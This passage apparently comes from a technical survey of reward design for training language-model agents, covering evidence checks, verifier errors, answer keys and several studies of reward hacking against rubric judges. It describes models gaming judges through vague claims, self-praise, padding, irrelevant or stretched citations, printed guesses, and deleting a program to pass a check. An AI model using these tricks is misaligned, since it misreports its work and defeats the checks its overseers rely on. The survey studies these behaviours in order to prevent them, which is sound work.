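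The models that proposed the checklist's steps hadn't seen what those steps would reveal, and nobody checked each finding against the network data. A claim could therefore earn credit even if it was unsupported or false, as long as stronger models expected it.

The team trained Qwen3-4B on alerts from a simulated attack recorded in 2000, then tested it on 1,400 alerts from a different network recorded in 2018. The results for the final verdicts, averaged over three runs, were:

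| Agent | F1 | Harmless alerts called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.6 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained on this task | 70.1 | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, checklist in reverse order | 74.9 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 81.0 | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, full method | 86.9 | 4.9% |

This is good evidence that the reward improved triage and that the ranking helped, but much weaker evidence that the agent supported its findings, because an agent can reach the right verdict without a sound investigation. Each alert has a signature that identifies the detection rule that triggered it. Zloof and colleagues didn't measure how well the signature alone separates attacks from harmless traffic, so the agent may have reached some correct verdicts by recognizing signatures.

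They propose an audit that would check the claims in the agent's reasoning against the evidence available at that point and track the number of claims and the length of the reasoning during training. They also suggest running a sample of the proposed questions to see whether those with higher rewards retrieve more of the checklist findings. They haven't done either yet. The audit would have to distinguish hypotheses from assertions, because both can match the same checklist item. Asking whether an attacker controls a machine is a normal part of an investigation, but stating it as fact requires evidence.

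### Checking the chain behind an answer

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train agents to answer difficult questions by searching the web, and they make evidence part of the reward. One question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organizations. The clues lead through a hospital and its city to a scenic road, and the agent must find who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent can find the answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, from the last few clues alone.

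Their citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) measure how much of the chain the agent has established:

1. Before training, a language model splits the question into single factual statements, with placeholders for the people, places and things that the agent has to identify.
2. A judge reads the agent's final response and looks for the name of each hidden entity. A statement moves to the next check only if the response names every entity in it.
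3. A program collects the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, up to a limit of 20 pages. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each statement with the names filled in.
4. The program links the supported statements that share an entity. Starting from the final answer, it keeps only the statements it can reach through these links.

The rubric reward is the share of statements that pass all the checks. A remembered fact earns nothing unless the agent retrieved and cited text that supports it.

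This reward is combined with the outcome reward, which is 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise:

reward = (1 − α) × outcome + α × outcome × evidence

Here, evidence is the rollout's rubric reward divided by the highest rubric reward in its group, and α is 0.3. A wrong answer earns 0 however good its citations are. A right answer earns 0.7 with no evidence and 1 with the best evidence in the group.

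A lucky guess therefore earns at least 70% of the reward. How much the evidence term discourages guessing depends on the rest of the group. The table shows the advantage of an unsupported correct answer in a group of eight.

| Other rollouts in the group | Outcome reward only | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seven wrong answers | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| One right answer with full evidence, six wrong answers | +1.73 | +1.30 |
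| Two right answers with full evidence, five more unsupported right answers | 0 | −0.58 |

If an unsupported guess is the only right answer, the evidence term has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in reward. Training discourages guesses only once right answers with better evidence are common.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on example searches, then trained each with GRPO under both rewards. Each attempt could use at most 64,000 tokens during GRPO, and they tested the models with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on four search benchmarks.

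| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| Outcome reward | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| Outcome and evidence | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

Models trained with the outcome reward did better than the fine-tuned models at the limit used in training, but slightly worse at a higher limit. Doubling the limit added 7 to 8 points for the fine-tuned models and only about 1 for the outcome-trained ones. This fits the explanation that outcome training taught the agents to stop early. Their number of tool calls also fell as training continued. On the question about the road, the larger outcome-trained agent answered correctly after 21 rounds while still unsure which city the clues described. The agent trained with evidence took 41 rounds and identified the city as Kingston, Ontario.

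The amount of supporting evidence improved less. On a set of questions that all three versions of the 30B model solved, each question had 10.1 statements on average. The outcome-trained agent established 4.0 of them, the fine-tuned agent 4.5, and the agent trained with evidence 5.2, which still left about half unproven.

Zhang and colleagues also changed parts of the reward for the 4B model and tested it at the longer limit:

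| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 36.6 |
| No check that the response names the entities | 34.3 |
| No check that the statements link to the answer | 31.9 |
| Evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1 |

The last row uses the same partial scores without the gate, a comparison that the vulnerability experiments lacked. It did worse than the outcome reward alone, which scored 28.7. When few rollouts in a group are right, a wrong answer with good citations can score above the group's average, so training reinforces it. Raising α, the weight on evidence, to 0.5 lowered the score to 32.4. Together these results favour making a fairly small part of the credit for a right answer depend on evidence.

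### Numbers that must come from the data

Numbers are easier to trace than statements about a web page. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Business Intelligence via Data-to-Insight Discovery Agent*, trained an agent to investigate business problems at an Alibaba delivery service, such as a fall in sales. The agent queries a database, runs Python code and records its findings. A program checks whether each number in its reasoning appears in data it has already retrieved, and scores the result as

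score = 0.01m − 0.1n, limited to between −1 and 0.1

where m is the count of traceable numbers and n the count of untraceable ones. By the break-even rule, stating a number raises the expected score only if it has more than a 91% chance of appearing in the data. But this penalty is capped too, and an agent that has listed no traceable numbers reaches the cap after ten untraceable ones.

A second rule applies to each finding the agent records. An LLM judge first decides whether the finding is valid, which here means that it identifies an important factor and follows logically. An invalid finding loses 2 points. A valid new finding earns 1 point minus 0.4 for each untraceable number, but never less than 0.1. Under this rule, a valid new finding with three or even thirty invented numbers still earns 0.1, which is more than the agent would get for recording nothing.

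Heavy penalties for untraceable numbers can also suddenly shorten the agent's reasoning and cause training to collapse, so the team added a reward for keeping the reasoning within a set length range. A similar problem occurs in factual question answering, where models fall back on answering "I don't know".

After 50 steps of investigation, the trained 8-billion-parameter agent had produced about 70% fewer untraceable numbers than a 32-billion-parameter model that the team had only prompted. The penalty for untraceable numbers may not be the cause, because the trained agent had two other advantages. It first learned from example investigations that the team had filtered to remove those with untraceable numbers, and it kept its notes in a structured record that the larger model lacked. The team's ablations removed two other safeguards, which block reinforcement of badly formatted steps and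 invalid findings, but none removed the penalty, so its effect is unknown.

### Where false indicators come from

A false indicator, like a number, may have a source. Kim and colleagues sort false indicators into ten types, which fall into three groups by origin. The examples below adapt their types to the invented script and treat its reserved addresses as ordinary ones.

| Origin | Type of error | Example |
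|---|---|---|
| A real indicator | Wrong type | `192.0.2.10` reported as a domain name |
| | Malformed | `htps:/example.net/config` |
| | Too broad or too narrow | `example.net/con` for a longer path |
| | Near copy | `ample.net`, with the first letters missing |
| Other text in the script | Harmless shared service | A public site that reports the user's IP address |
| | Not an indicator | A variable name such as `fileserver` |
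| Outside the script | Copied from the instructions | A sample address in the prompt |
| | Generic placeholder | `192.168.1.1`, common on home networks |
| | Invalid string | `maa1` |
| | Plausible invention | `198.51.100.7` |

Before training, Qwen3-8B copied from the instructions most often when recovering the real indicator required following the script's logic. The strongest models made more near copies and more errors of breadth. They also invented plausible addresses more often as recovery became harder.

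After training, the small model also copied from the instructions less often, and a larger share of its remaining errors came from the script. Access to string tools reduced copying more than training did. The reward never checked where an indicator came from, but it could still discourage copying, because a sample address from the prompt should never match the reference lists. As with recall, the initial fine-tuning may account for some of the change.

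These errors probably shouldn't all carry the same penalty during training. Suppose an agent that works through the loop gets the exact address 40% of the time and a near copy the other 60%. If a correct address earns 1 point and any false one loses 1, reporting the result averages −0.2, so the agent does better by reporting nothing. If a near copy loses only 0.5, reporting averages +0.1. An agent that invents addresses still loses the full point for each wrong one, so if it is right 5% of the time, it averages −0.9. The smaller penalty for near copies gives the agent a reason to decode the address without making it worthwhile to invent one.

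The near copy may be worse for a defender, though, because a program can easily filter out sample addresses from the prompt, whereas `ample.net` could be an innocent company's website. Kim and colleagues warn that stronger models make more plausible errors, which may need closer checking. A lower penalty therefore makes more sense early in training than for a model about to go into use. It should also apply only to values close to an entry in the answer key, or the agent could get the lower penalty by listing random text from the script. None of the experiments here compares graded penalties with equal ones.

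### What evidence checks miss

A citation can be real but irrelevant. One of Zhang and colleagues' questions describes a spy who helped a journalist research a novel, and asks for the journalist's nationality. The correct answer was Australian. The outcome-trained agent couldn't identify the spy, but answered "American" and cited a biography of David Ignatius, an American journalist who writes spy novels. The biography may well support that description of Ignatius, but nothing connects him to the spy in the question.

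CaRR's link check targets this problem, but an agent can also stretch a source to fit a clue. The agent trained with evidence answered the same question correctly. According to one clue, the spy's husband gave himself away to a group of foreign officers, but in the agent's source, an old acquaintance recognized him. The agent acknowledged the mismatch in its reasoning and cited the source anyway. The paper presents this as a complete solution.

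A strict check can also penalize correct inference. In a sample result from the business database, the average order is worth 15.2 at weekends and 12.3 on weekdays. An agent could correctly conclude that weekend orders are about 24% larger, but 24 doesn't appear in the data. As Wu and colleagues describe the rule, the agent would lose points unless it first calculated the number in Python and got it as output. Similarly, an agent might have good grounds for the address after reasoning through the script's loop, even though no tool output contains it.

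Requiring a recorded calculation would help, but an agent could type a guess into Python and print it. A program that only searches the record for the number would then accept the guess. A safer check would rerun the calculation from the retrieved data.

For exact values, a designer can often make guessing impractical instead. Zloof and colleagues replaced the IP addresses in their training data while keeping the structure of the network, which also prevents the agent from relying on published attacker addresses. A designer could also replace the hidden address in each training script with a random name. Eight random letters have about 209 billion possible combinations, so a match would be strong evidence that the agent had decoded the address, even if it didn't show its work. This doesn't help with a verdict, which has only two possible values, or with an explanation of a root cause, which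 a model may guess from familiar patterns.

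## Grading errors and incomplete answer keys

A designer can make an exact value unguessable, but grading an explanation of a root cause usually requires a language model, which will accept some wrong explanations. Answer keys also have errors, because their writers can miss things. Accepting false claims increases the incentive to invent findings, while rejecting true claims reduces the incentive to report real ones.

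### When an invented claim gets through

Suppose an accepted claim earns 1 point, a rejected one loses c points, and the verifier accepts a share f of invented claims. Inventing a claim then earns on average

f − (1 − f)c

This is more than silence earns when

f > c / (1 + c)

The break-even rule for honest guessing also applies to invented claims, with the verifier's error rate in place of the agent's chance of being right. At a penalty of 1, inventing claims raises the expected reward if the verifier accepts more than half of them. At a penalty of 0.1, the threshold falls to 9%, and with no penalty, any error rate above zero is enough.

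A lower error rate still affects honest guesses. If a verifier accepts a fifth of false claims, a wrong guess has a 20% chance of earning the point. With a penalty of 1, this reduces the confidence needed to justify stating a finding from 50% to 37.5%.

A low average error rate can also hide a type of claim that the judge often wrongly accepts. Suppose that, at a penalty of 1, a judge accepts 5% of invented addresses and 60% of vaguely worded causes. If the two were equally common, the average would be 32.5%, well below the threshold. But an invented address would earn −0.9 on average and a vague cause +0.2, so training would teach the agent to write vague causes. The relevant error rate is the one for claims the agent learns to make, which can rise during training even if the judge doesn't change.

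### True findings missing from the answer key

Suppose the invented script also writes a second file, which the answer key mistakenly omits. Report A lists the four indicators in the key. A better report adds the second file as a fifth, and an exact-match verifier counts it as false. Under Kim and colleagues' reward for script analysis, with the same simplifications as before, the better report scores 9.1, below both report A (11.5) and report B, which missed an address (10.5). If seven agents in a group list only the four indicators and one adds the fifth, GRPO gives the more complete report an advantage of −2.65, which trains the model to leave out the correct finding.

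If the answer key omits a share u of the true findings of some kind, an agent certain of a finding of that kind earns (1 − u) − uc on average for reporting it. This is positive only when u is below 1 / (1 + c).

| Penalty for a rejected claim | Inventing pays if the verifier accepts more than | Reporting a certain finding stops paying if the key omits more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
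| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

Changing the penalty reduces one problem but worsens the other. A penalty of 9 protects against a very careless verifier, but it requires an answer key that contains at least 90% of the true findings.

A judge that rejects correct findings has the same effect as a gap in the answer key. A gap may do more damage, though, because it penalizes the same finding every time, while a judge's mistakes can vary between rollouts. Gaps are also likely to be most common among the hardest findings, because the key's author had trouble with them too. A key that omits 5% of all findings might omit half of those hidden in a loop.

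A reward can avoid penalizing true findings missing from the answer key by giving all unlisted findings 0 points, much as *VULPO* ignores extra vulnerabilities in vulnerable code, but it then no longer discourages invented findings. For script analysis, a designer could subtract points for an unlisted address only if a program can't find it in the script or in the agent's recorded tool output. This would spare many true findings and still penalize invented addresses.

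### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data for AI, studied how much a model takes advantage of a judge's errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which agrees with frontier models much more often. The runs were otherwise set up the same way.

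Every 25 steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 held-out questions per subject. The training judge and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers. The researchers then identified the criteria that the training judge credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of those new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

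| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

In the same medical setting with GPT-4o-mini, models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

The exploitation rate can rise without the model learning to fool the judge, because random grading errors make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. The reward curves are better evidence that the model was learning to fool it, since GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising in both subjects after the panel's scores had levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, so training with the weak judge did improve the model at first.

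HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar pattern. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says this lost a quarter of the gain, but its table implies about a fifth. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

The panel can be wrong, which matters most for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, this judge matched the experts about as well as each panel member did, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

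The exploitation rate is the share of new credits that were wrong. None of these percentages is f, the share of false claims that a judge accepts. For example, if an answer meets 10 of 100 criteria and a judge credits those 10 plus 9 of the other 90, f is 10%, but 47% of the judge's credits are wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues also report each judge's errors before training. GPT-4o-mini gave credit wrongly in 10.3% of all its judgments in medicine and 19.8% in science, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. Dividing each figure by the share of criteria that the answers failed to meet would give f, but the paper doesn't report that share for those answers. The panel's scores for the untrained model suggest it was roughly 70% to 75%. If so, f was about 14% in medicine and 27% in science for GPT-4o-mini, and about 7% in both fields for GPT-OSS-120B.

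Even a 7% chance of acceptance would be enough for an invented statement to raise the expected score here, because every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight and a rejected statement usually lost no points. The exception was a small group of criteria that required the answer to be free of errors or of particular content.

### What the judges wrongly accepted

The researchers collected 53,447 credits from the four runs that the panel had unanimously rejected, and had language models sort them by cause. The examples below illustrate the three categories using the earlier driver vulnerability, in which the code requests memory without checking whether the request succeeded.

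| Type of error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer met only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the missing check and the resulting crash, and the report mentions only the crash |
| The judge filled in something unstated | 34.6% | The report recommends adding a check but never says that one is missing |
| The judge matched too loosely | 29.4% | The report describes "a memory-safety problem" |

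The three types are nearly equal in size. In the largest subtype, at 32.9%, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In the next largest, at 21.1%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and changed little during training. Changing the criteria might therefore help with either judge. Splitting "names the missing check and the crash" into two criteria would remove the most common mistake, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. The split would also give partial credit for the easier half, which carries risks.

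The researchers propose a way to detect when training stops improving the model, without using a panel. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers to each test question while it can see the rubric. The researchers then compare how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. The gap tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the judge's own score gave no sign that training should stop.

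### Failures missing from the rubric

Even a perfect judge would reward bad behaviour that the rubric didn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medicine, using the strong judge to grade its answers, and then had three frontier models compare its answers with the untrained model's. The frontier models chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

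| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the decline. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test whether training a model on rubrics with more weight on avoiding errors would prevent the decline.

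The comparison without the rubric isn't neutral either. Its judges had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several mistakes. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's short answers. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers lengthened less, its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The evidence that the trained model's answers became longer and less accurate is stronger than the evidence that they became much worse overall.

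With the stronger judge, overall quality fell less than half as much in medicine and about a fifth as much in science, but the judge still couldn't penalize faults that the rubric didn't list. In script analysis, an answer key that lists only correct indicators has the same flaw, which is why reports B and C tied under the five-criterion rubric.

### Why cheap judges did well in another study

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They tested 52 language models as judges and used 12 of them to train small Qwen3 models with GRPO. The tasks came from HealthBench and from PRBench, which has legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics. Three frontier models then graded the trained models' answers, again using the rubrics.

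The table shows part of the HealthBench results. Agreement is an F1 score that measures how closely each judge matched the frontier models before training. The other columns give the scores of the models trained with each judge.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | 8B model | 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
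| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | – |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Agreement was a poor predictor of which judge would train the best model. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, was one of the best choices despite middling agreement. Averaged over all three subjects, the 8B model trained with Gemma scored 0.01 lower than it did when trained with the best available judge, and achieved 95% of the possible improvement. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma, compared with $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 under the more careful procedure used for the final evaluation.

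These averages make choosing Gemma look a little safer than it was, because the researchers picked it after seeing the training results. A designer choosing in advance might do worse. The researchers also tried a rule that could be applied in advance, taking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy. It captured 82% of the improvement on average but only 46% on the full HealthBench test. They did not train any model with Claude Opus 4.6 or either of the other two final graders, so it is unknown whether paying for one of them would have helped.

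Training with some judges made models worse. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the 1.7B model's answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models as often as Gemma 4 26B did, yet every model trained with Qwen3 8B as the judge finished far below its starting score. Plesner and colleagues don't know why. Two judges with the same overall agreement can make different errors, and a model in training will encounter some of those errors much more often than others.

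The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, for several reasons.

An inexpensive judge can be strong. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the inexpensive judges here, was the strong judge in the Scale AI study. Its agreement was about 92% in that study and 82% to 83% in this one. Those percentages aren't directly comparable, but its ranking among the judges is still informative. Gemma 4 26B was 3 to 5 points below it. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the Scale AI study, was 9 points below it in medicine and 16 in science.

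The training runs also differed in length. Plesner and colleagues scored their models after about 100 steps on HealthBench and 50 on PRBench. In the Scale AI study, the models trained with the weak and strong judges were only 1.2 points apart on HealthBench after 100 steps, but the gap grew to 3.9 points by step 450. If the study had stopped at step 100, its results would also have suggested that a weak judge was good enough. Both studies used roughly 120 to 130 questions per step, though Scale AI sampled twice as many answers to each question.

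The studies also measured different things. Plesner and colleagues used rubrics to evaluate the final models and didn't test for reward hacking, so answers that satisfied the rubric but became worse in other ways would have counted as improvements. Answer lengths on PRBench suggest this could have happened. With every judge, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off. The scores can't show whether the extra length was useful detail or padding.

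The rubrics may also have mattered. HealthBench and PRBench subtract points for some undesirable content, while all the criteria in the Scale AI training data had positive weights. By the earlier calculation, penalizing bad content reduces how much reward a model can gain by exploiting a judge's occasional errors. Neither study varied the penalties separately, and neither repeated its runs enough to show how much of a small difference was due to chance.

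The results support using an inexpensive judge that has done well on similar material, with a stronger judge checking a sample of answers throughout training. They give much less support to relying on the inexpensive judge's scores alone for hundreds of steps.

### Which biases a model finds

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's many errors the model has learned to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately adds a known error to the grading. Its test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other checks for a particular feature unrelated to quality, which earns the answer an extra 0.5. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see when the model starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of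 the task.

They tried four features: particular words, a rigid output format, phrases that wish the reader well, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each one on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
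|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones. On both sets of tasks, the model found features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it, until it is common enough for the bonus to take over. Six runs are few for a general rule, but the order also held with larger and smaller bonuses.

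After that, exploitation grew faster for features that were easier to produce. When told to include a given feature, the untrained model produced the rigid format 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time. The rigid format spread much more slowly than the others once the model had found it.

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A designer who checked that run for exploitation after 100 or even 400 steps would have found nothing wrong. In technical reports, the equivalent might be a sentence such as "all values were verified by decoding the script", which the agent can write without verifying anything and which might earn a higher score from a judge that doesn't check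 the tool record.

The planted bonus is simpler than most real biases. It is large and depends on one feature, which a second judge looks for in every answer. Real judges have several weaker preferences at once, so these runs are better evidence about the order in which a model finds biases than about how long it will take to find them in practice.

The researchers also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It has access to the tasks, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus, and it compares early answers with later ones. In all six runs, its best version placed the start of exploitation within the reference range or at most 6 steps outside it. Two simpler monitors that examined each training step separately missed three of the six. The comparison covers only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

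### Leaving exact values to a program

A report doesn't need the same verifier for every part. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, describe a method called RLR³ that chooses one for each criterion. They developed it at Huawei for questions about images, but the procedure would suit a technical report:

1. Before training, language models write a rubric for each question and mark which criteria a program can check, such as a number, a time or a position in the image.
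2. For those criteria, a language model extracts the value that the answer gives. It can't see the correct value, so it can't copy that into the result by mistake.
3. A program compares the extracted value with the correct one.
4. For the remaining criteria, a judge compares the answer with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The scores are combined, with a gate. The reward is 0 if the answer fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

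The extractor may only pass the program values that the answer contains. It may not reduce a complicated question to "true" for the program to check, because the extractor would then be making the judgment. In a vulnerability report, for example, a program could check the file and line number, but a judge would still need to assess the explanation of the root cause.

Yu and colleagues tested the grading by writing 1,000 answers meant to fail, 250 of each of four kinds, and counting how often the grader gave undeserved credit. These figures are the closest to f in the four studies.

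| Grading method | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Grader can also see the image | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Grader can also see the correct values | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to check values | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, all four methods were right about 95% of the time, so testing only on those would have missed the differences between them. By the break-even rule, a penalty of 0.25 discourages invention if the verifier accepts less than 20% of invented claims. Against answers written to fool the grader, RLR³ would accept slightly less than 20%, and the versions without a program or with the correct values visible would accept slightly more. But a model in training would repeat whichever tricks worked, so its success rate could rise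 well above these averages.

When answers were written to fool the grader, RLR³ gave undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria checked by a program, compared with 13.7% of those graded by the judge. The program's comparison may be exact, but a language model first has to find the value in the answer, and the answer can mislead it. Script analysis can avoid this step by requiring the agent to put each indicator in a fixed field that a program can read directly.

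Models trained with RLR³ averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 image benchmarks, depending on the training data. Models trained with a reward for the final answer alone averaged 76.4 to 77.4, and the untrained model averaged 73.5. The gains were modest but appeared with all three sets of training data. RLR³ also adds the rubric, the gate and a different way of scaling scores, so the gains don't measure the benefit of the program alone. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks.

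### Labels of uncertain quality

A program that grades findings against an answer key can be no more accurate than the key. When part of the key comes from a less reliable source, a designer can give those entries less weight. Kim and colleagues, for example, give 0.40 credit for an indicator that only a stronger model found. A true finding missing from the main list then earns partial credit instead of counting as false.

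A lower weight reduces the reward for matching a bad entry, but the reward stays positive. If the stronger model mistook a harmless address for an indicator, an agent that repeats the mistake still earns 0.40. It might be safer to use uncertain entries only to cancel the penalty, so that matching one earns 0. The agent would then have no reason to copy the stronger model's mistakes, but it would also gain nothing from reporting a true finding that is missing from the main list.

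### Findings proved by action

An agent can sometimes prove a finding by demonstrating it, so the verifier doesn't need a complete answer key. An agent that claims to understand a program's password check can submit a password that the program accepts. One that claims to have found a vulnerability can submit an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. A crash is also evidence for a second vulnerability that nobody had listed.

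The test has to require the right action. Suppose an agent must find the malicious part of a program and disable it, and the verifier checks only that the malicious behaviour has stopped. The agent could then pass by deleting the whole program without analysing it. The verifier should therefore also run the program's legitimate functions to check that they still work.

The verifier should give credit only when both checks pass. If it instead added them at 0.5 each, an agent could earn 0.5 by deleting the whole program or by leaving it unchanged, since the unchanged program still does its legitimate work. Where the program has several malicious parts, the verifier can still give partial credit for each part the agent disables, provided the legitimate functions keep working.

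Such tests need a safe place to run the program and a reliable way to trigger the behaviour, which is why Li and colleagues relied on a judge for so many vulnerabilities. They can also reject true findings. If a script contacts `example.net/config` only on a certain date, a test run on any other day will show no connection, and the verifier will count a correct address as invented. To avoid this, the designer can have the agent state the condition that triggers the connection, then run the script under that condition.
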